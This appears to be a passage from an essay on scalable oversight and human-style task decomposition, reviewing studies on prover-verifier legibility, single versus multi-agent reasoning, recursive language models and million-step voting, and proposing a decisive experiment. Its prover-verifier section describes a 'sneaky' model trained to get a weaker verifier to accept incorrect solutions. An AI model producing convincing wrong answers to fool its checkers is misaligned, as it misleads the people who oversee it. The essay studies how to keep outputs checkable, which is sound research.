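Human-style decomposition requires steps that people can follow, which may reduce a model's performance even when it does all the work itself. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) measured this effect at OpenAI using grade-school mathematics in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*. When they rewarded a model from the GPT-4 family only for correct answers, its accuracy rose, but its solutions became longer and, late in training, largely unintelligible.

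OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) reports that people who had 45 seconds to check each solution made nearly twice as many errors on solutions from heavily trained models as on solutions from less heavily trained ones.

To keep the solutions readable, Kirchner and colleagues set up a game between the model and a verifier trained with about a thousandth as much computation. The verifier learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. The larger model then earned reward for getting the verifier to accept correct solutions or, when told to be "sneaky", incorrect ones. Before the next round, the verifier trained on the incorrect solutions it had accepted, so that the same trick would not work again.

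After several rounds of training, people could check the honest solutions as well as they could before it. The model's accuracy had also improved, but only about half as much as that of a model trained only for correctness. Kirchner and colleagues call this shortfall a legibility tax.

Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put the earlier result at about 60% accuracy, compared with 80%. They largely avoided this loss by using two models. They trained a solver only to get the right answer, and a translator to rewrite the solution so that a weaker verifier could check it, without changing the answer. On 1,024 test problems, the solver got 57.0% right, the translator 56.9%, and a model trained in roughly the original way 22.3%. Kim and Lee note that this last model may have done badly partly because it had no space for reasoning before writing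 its proof.

This is encouraging for capability, although it takes more compute to run, since a second model writes a second solution. Kim and Lee also did not test whether people find the translations easier to check. And a translator only has to arrive at the solver's answer, not explain how the solver found it. That is enough in mathematics, where a proof can be checked without knowing how it was found, but it would help much less with a forecast based on a pattern that people cannot check.

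### Teams of models and single models at equal cost

Participants in an online discussion about agents built from language models disagreed about whether splitting up work helps modern models. One knew of no natural task where handing subproblems to separate processes beat a good prompt. Another saw a 50% chance that hiding context from those processes would clearly improve performance by about as much as chain of thought had. A third cited Voyager, which plays Minecraft using several connected components, as an example of structure that already helped.

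Many teams of models have since scored well, but they usually do more reasoning than the single models they are compared with. To remove this advantage, Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, gave both sides the same number of thinking tokens (the text a model writes while it reasons). They tested Qwen3, a version of DeepSeek-R1 and two sizes of Gemini 2.5 on questions that require linking several facts.

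A single model could use the whole budget on one line of thought. The closest decomposed equivalent had a planner that split the question into ordered steps, workers that shared the budget equally, and a final call that combined their results. Other teams worked on separate subtasks in parallel, took on different roles, debated, or answered independently and let a judge choose. The averages below cover all four models and both sets of questions.

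| Arrangement | 100 thinking tokens | 500 thinking tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Single model | 29.0% | 39.0% |
| Ordered steps | 36.4% | 37.6% |
| Parallel subtasks | 32.2% | 34.2% |
| Debate | 37.0% | 38.0% |

Tran and Kiela discount the smallest budget, because 100 tokens are too few for useful reasoning. They report that at every larger budget the single model was the best or statistically tied with the best. The gaps are small. On one set of questions, the larger Gemini model scored higher with ordered steps (66%) than alone (60%) at 500 tokens. Gemini's interface did not reliably control the amount of thinking, so the results for the other models are probably more trustworthy.

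Tran and Kiela also offer a theoretical reason to expect this. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything the single model can see, and M the messages that one worker writes for another. Since the messages are produced from C, they can't contain more information about the answer:

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

Here, *I* measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The inequality is correct, but it concerns an ideal reader who can extract everything from C. Such a reader already knows the factors of any 200-digit number it is given, but a real model does not, and it would benefit greatly from a message that listed them. Tran and Kiela partly accept this point and predict that splitting will help when a model makes poor use of a long or noisy context.

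Christiano and colleagues did not require the team of copies used in amplification to be efficient. If ten copies working together do 10% better than one, their answers can still train a better model. But a rival developer can also let one model think ten times as long and then train the next model on its conclusions. If that produces better answers for the same computation, amplification needs more computation to train an equally good model, even though it works. Tran and Kiela's comparison is only indirect evidence on this, because they measured the computation used to run the teams and did not train anything on the results.

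Splitting has done best on long inputs, as Tran and Kiela's argument would predict. *Recursive Language Models* (2025) lets a model write code to inspect a long text and call itself on parts of it, instead of reading everything at once. The paper reports up to twice the performance of the base models and common alternatives, at a similar or lower average cost. On one research task with 6 to 11 million tokens of input, GPT-5 working this way cost an average of $0.99 per question. Having the cheaper GPT-5-mini read that much text would have cost an estimated $1.50 to $2.75.

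The recursive method also helped on texts short enough for the model to read. On OOLONG, a test that requires combining information from all over a long text, the recursive version of GPT-5 beat the ordinary one by 28.4%. But *Recursive Language Models Meet Uncertainty* (2026) compared the methods over a wider range of lengths and found that the recursive version often did worse than the base model on inputs below about 131,000 tokens. Splitting therefore met the competitiveness requirement on both running cost and capability for very long inputs, but on shorter ones it often added overhead without improving results.

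This boundary will probably move as models get better at using long contexts. Tran and Kiela cite earlier work in which, at equal computation, teamwork helped weaker models most, and its benefits shrank or reversed as models improved. If this continues, the relative disadvantage of splitting tasks will grow with capability, whereas Christiano's sublinear test requires the share of resources used for alignment to fall.

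### A million steps without a mistake

The most striking success for very small steps comes from *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025). The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of discs between three pegs, one at a time, without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. Twenty discs require 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. In earlier tests, leading reasoning models that had to write out the whole solution usually managed five or six discs, or at most 63 moves, before their success rate collapsed.

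Meyerson and colleagues gave each move to a separate call that saw only what it needed for that move. The system kept asking until one answer was k votes ahead of every other. If a single call is right with probability p, and all the wrong calls agree with each other, which is the worst case, the chance of choosing the right move is

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

Suppose p is 99%. Without voting, the system would typically fail after about 100 moves. With a lead of three votes, it makes about one mistake in every 970,000 moves and has a 34% chance of finishing the puzzle. With a lead of four, the chance rises to 99%, and the system needs only slightly more than four calls per move. The formula assumes that mistakes in different calls are independent, so the system also discards badly formatted answers, which tend to come from confused reasoning.

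The real system completed all of the moves without an error, and small models without special reasoning training were good enough. It was clearly more capable than a model that has to do everything in one long attempt. A single call can't check itself in this way, because it builds on each mistake as soon as it makes one.

However, the comparison did not hold computation equal, and the puzzle is almost ideal for splitting into steps. Meyerson and colleagues defined the steps in advance, and each move depends on very little context. They acknowledge that a short program can also solve the puzzle, so a single model that could write and run code would have done the same job with a tiny fraction of the computation.

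### Who chose the steps

What these results show about human-style decomposition depends on whether a person or a model split the problem. When a model chooses where to split, it may succeed because of a sense of what belongs together that no person shares. If it fails, it may have planned badly, and a person might have done better.

| Study | Who chose the steps | Main part tested | What it was compared with |
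|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues | People, through a program | Training cost | Training on correct answers |
| Programming relay | People, as they worked | Capability | Rough estimates for one person |
| Ought's film reviews | People | Capability | Judges with less evidence |
| Wu and colleagues | People, through a program | Training labour and capability | Summaries by people |
| EleutherAI | Mostly people, through worked examples | Capability | Direct answers |
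| Radhakrishnan and colleagues | A model, following people's examples | Capability | Chain of thought |
| Tran and Kiela | Mostly models, in formats people designed | Capability for a fixed running cost | One model with the same budget |
| *Recursive Language Models* | A model, by writing code | Running cost and capability | The same model without recursion |
| Meyerson and colleagues | People | Capability | One model doing the whole task |

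Steps that people chose worked very well on tasks with shuffled items and stacked discs, where someone already knew a complete method. They worked less well on film reviews and novels, where the evidence for a conclusion was scattered and nobody could say in advance which details would matter. This pattern fits the objection that small workers lose context, but the evidence is thin because none of the experiments on film reviews and novels compared decomposition with an end-to-end method on a similar budget.

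Experiments in which models chose the steps are more recent and better controlled, but they can't fill this gap. Tran and Kiela's planners wrote their steps in ordinary language, so a person could presumably have followed many of them. Nobody checked whether people would have split the questions differently or done better. A developer who let models choose steps by trial and error would also lose part of the safety argument, which relies on people understanding how the work fits together.

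The studies of language models also leave out distillation and repeated rounds of training. In 2018, these steps produced a working model from instructions that would have taken any tree too much computation to follow. They might do the same for film reviews, or they might only train the model to repeat the tree's mistakes more quickly.

### An experiment that could settle it

A decisive experiment would need a task that people can't judge but whose correct answers the experimenters will eventually learn. For example, models could read thousands of companies' documents and predict which suppliers will fail to deliver over the next year. The events would have to happen after the models' original training data ends, so that no model could remember the answer.

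Three copies of the same pretrained model would then train with equal total computation, including whatever it takes to produce their training targets:

- One trains end to end, with reward for correctly predicting outcomes from earlier years.
- One trains by iterated amplification. People who see only part of the material for 15 minutes choose the subquestions and combine the answers. They can look up earlier outcomes, but the model's reward depends only on their judgement.
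- One splits up its work however it likes and gets the same reward as the end-to-end model.

The experimenters would record accuracy, running cost, delay and hours of human work, then repeat everything with ten and a hundred times as much computation. A large developer could afford the labour. If a round took 50,000 sessions at $20 an hour, four rounds would cost $1 million at each scale. The experimenters should also include a second task with a well-understood structure, such as checking a large piece of software, because success on only one kind of task would not settle the dispute about tacit knowledge.

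The most useful result would be how much more computation amplification needs to match the end-to-end model. Suppose it needs three times as much at the smallest scale, twice as much at the next and one and a half times as much at the largest. The share of computation that goes to alignment then falls from 67% to 50% to 33%. That share would still be large, but it would shrink with scale, as Christiano's standard requires. If the factor instead rose from two to four to eight, careful developers would fall further behind with every generation of models.

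Amplification might also stop improving at a lower accuracy than the end-to-end model reaches, and no amount of extra computation would then close the gap. The copy that chose its own steps would help identify the cause. If it matched the end-to-end model, decomposition could work, and the restriction to human-sized steps would be the likely problem. If it stopped at about the same level as amplification, the task probably can't be split without losing something important, whoever chooses the steps.
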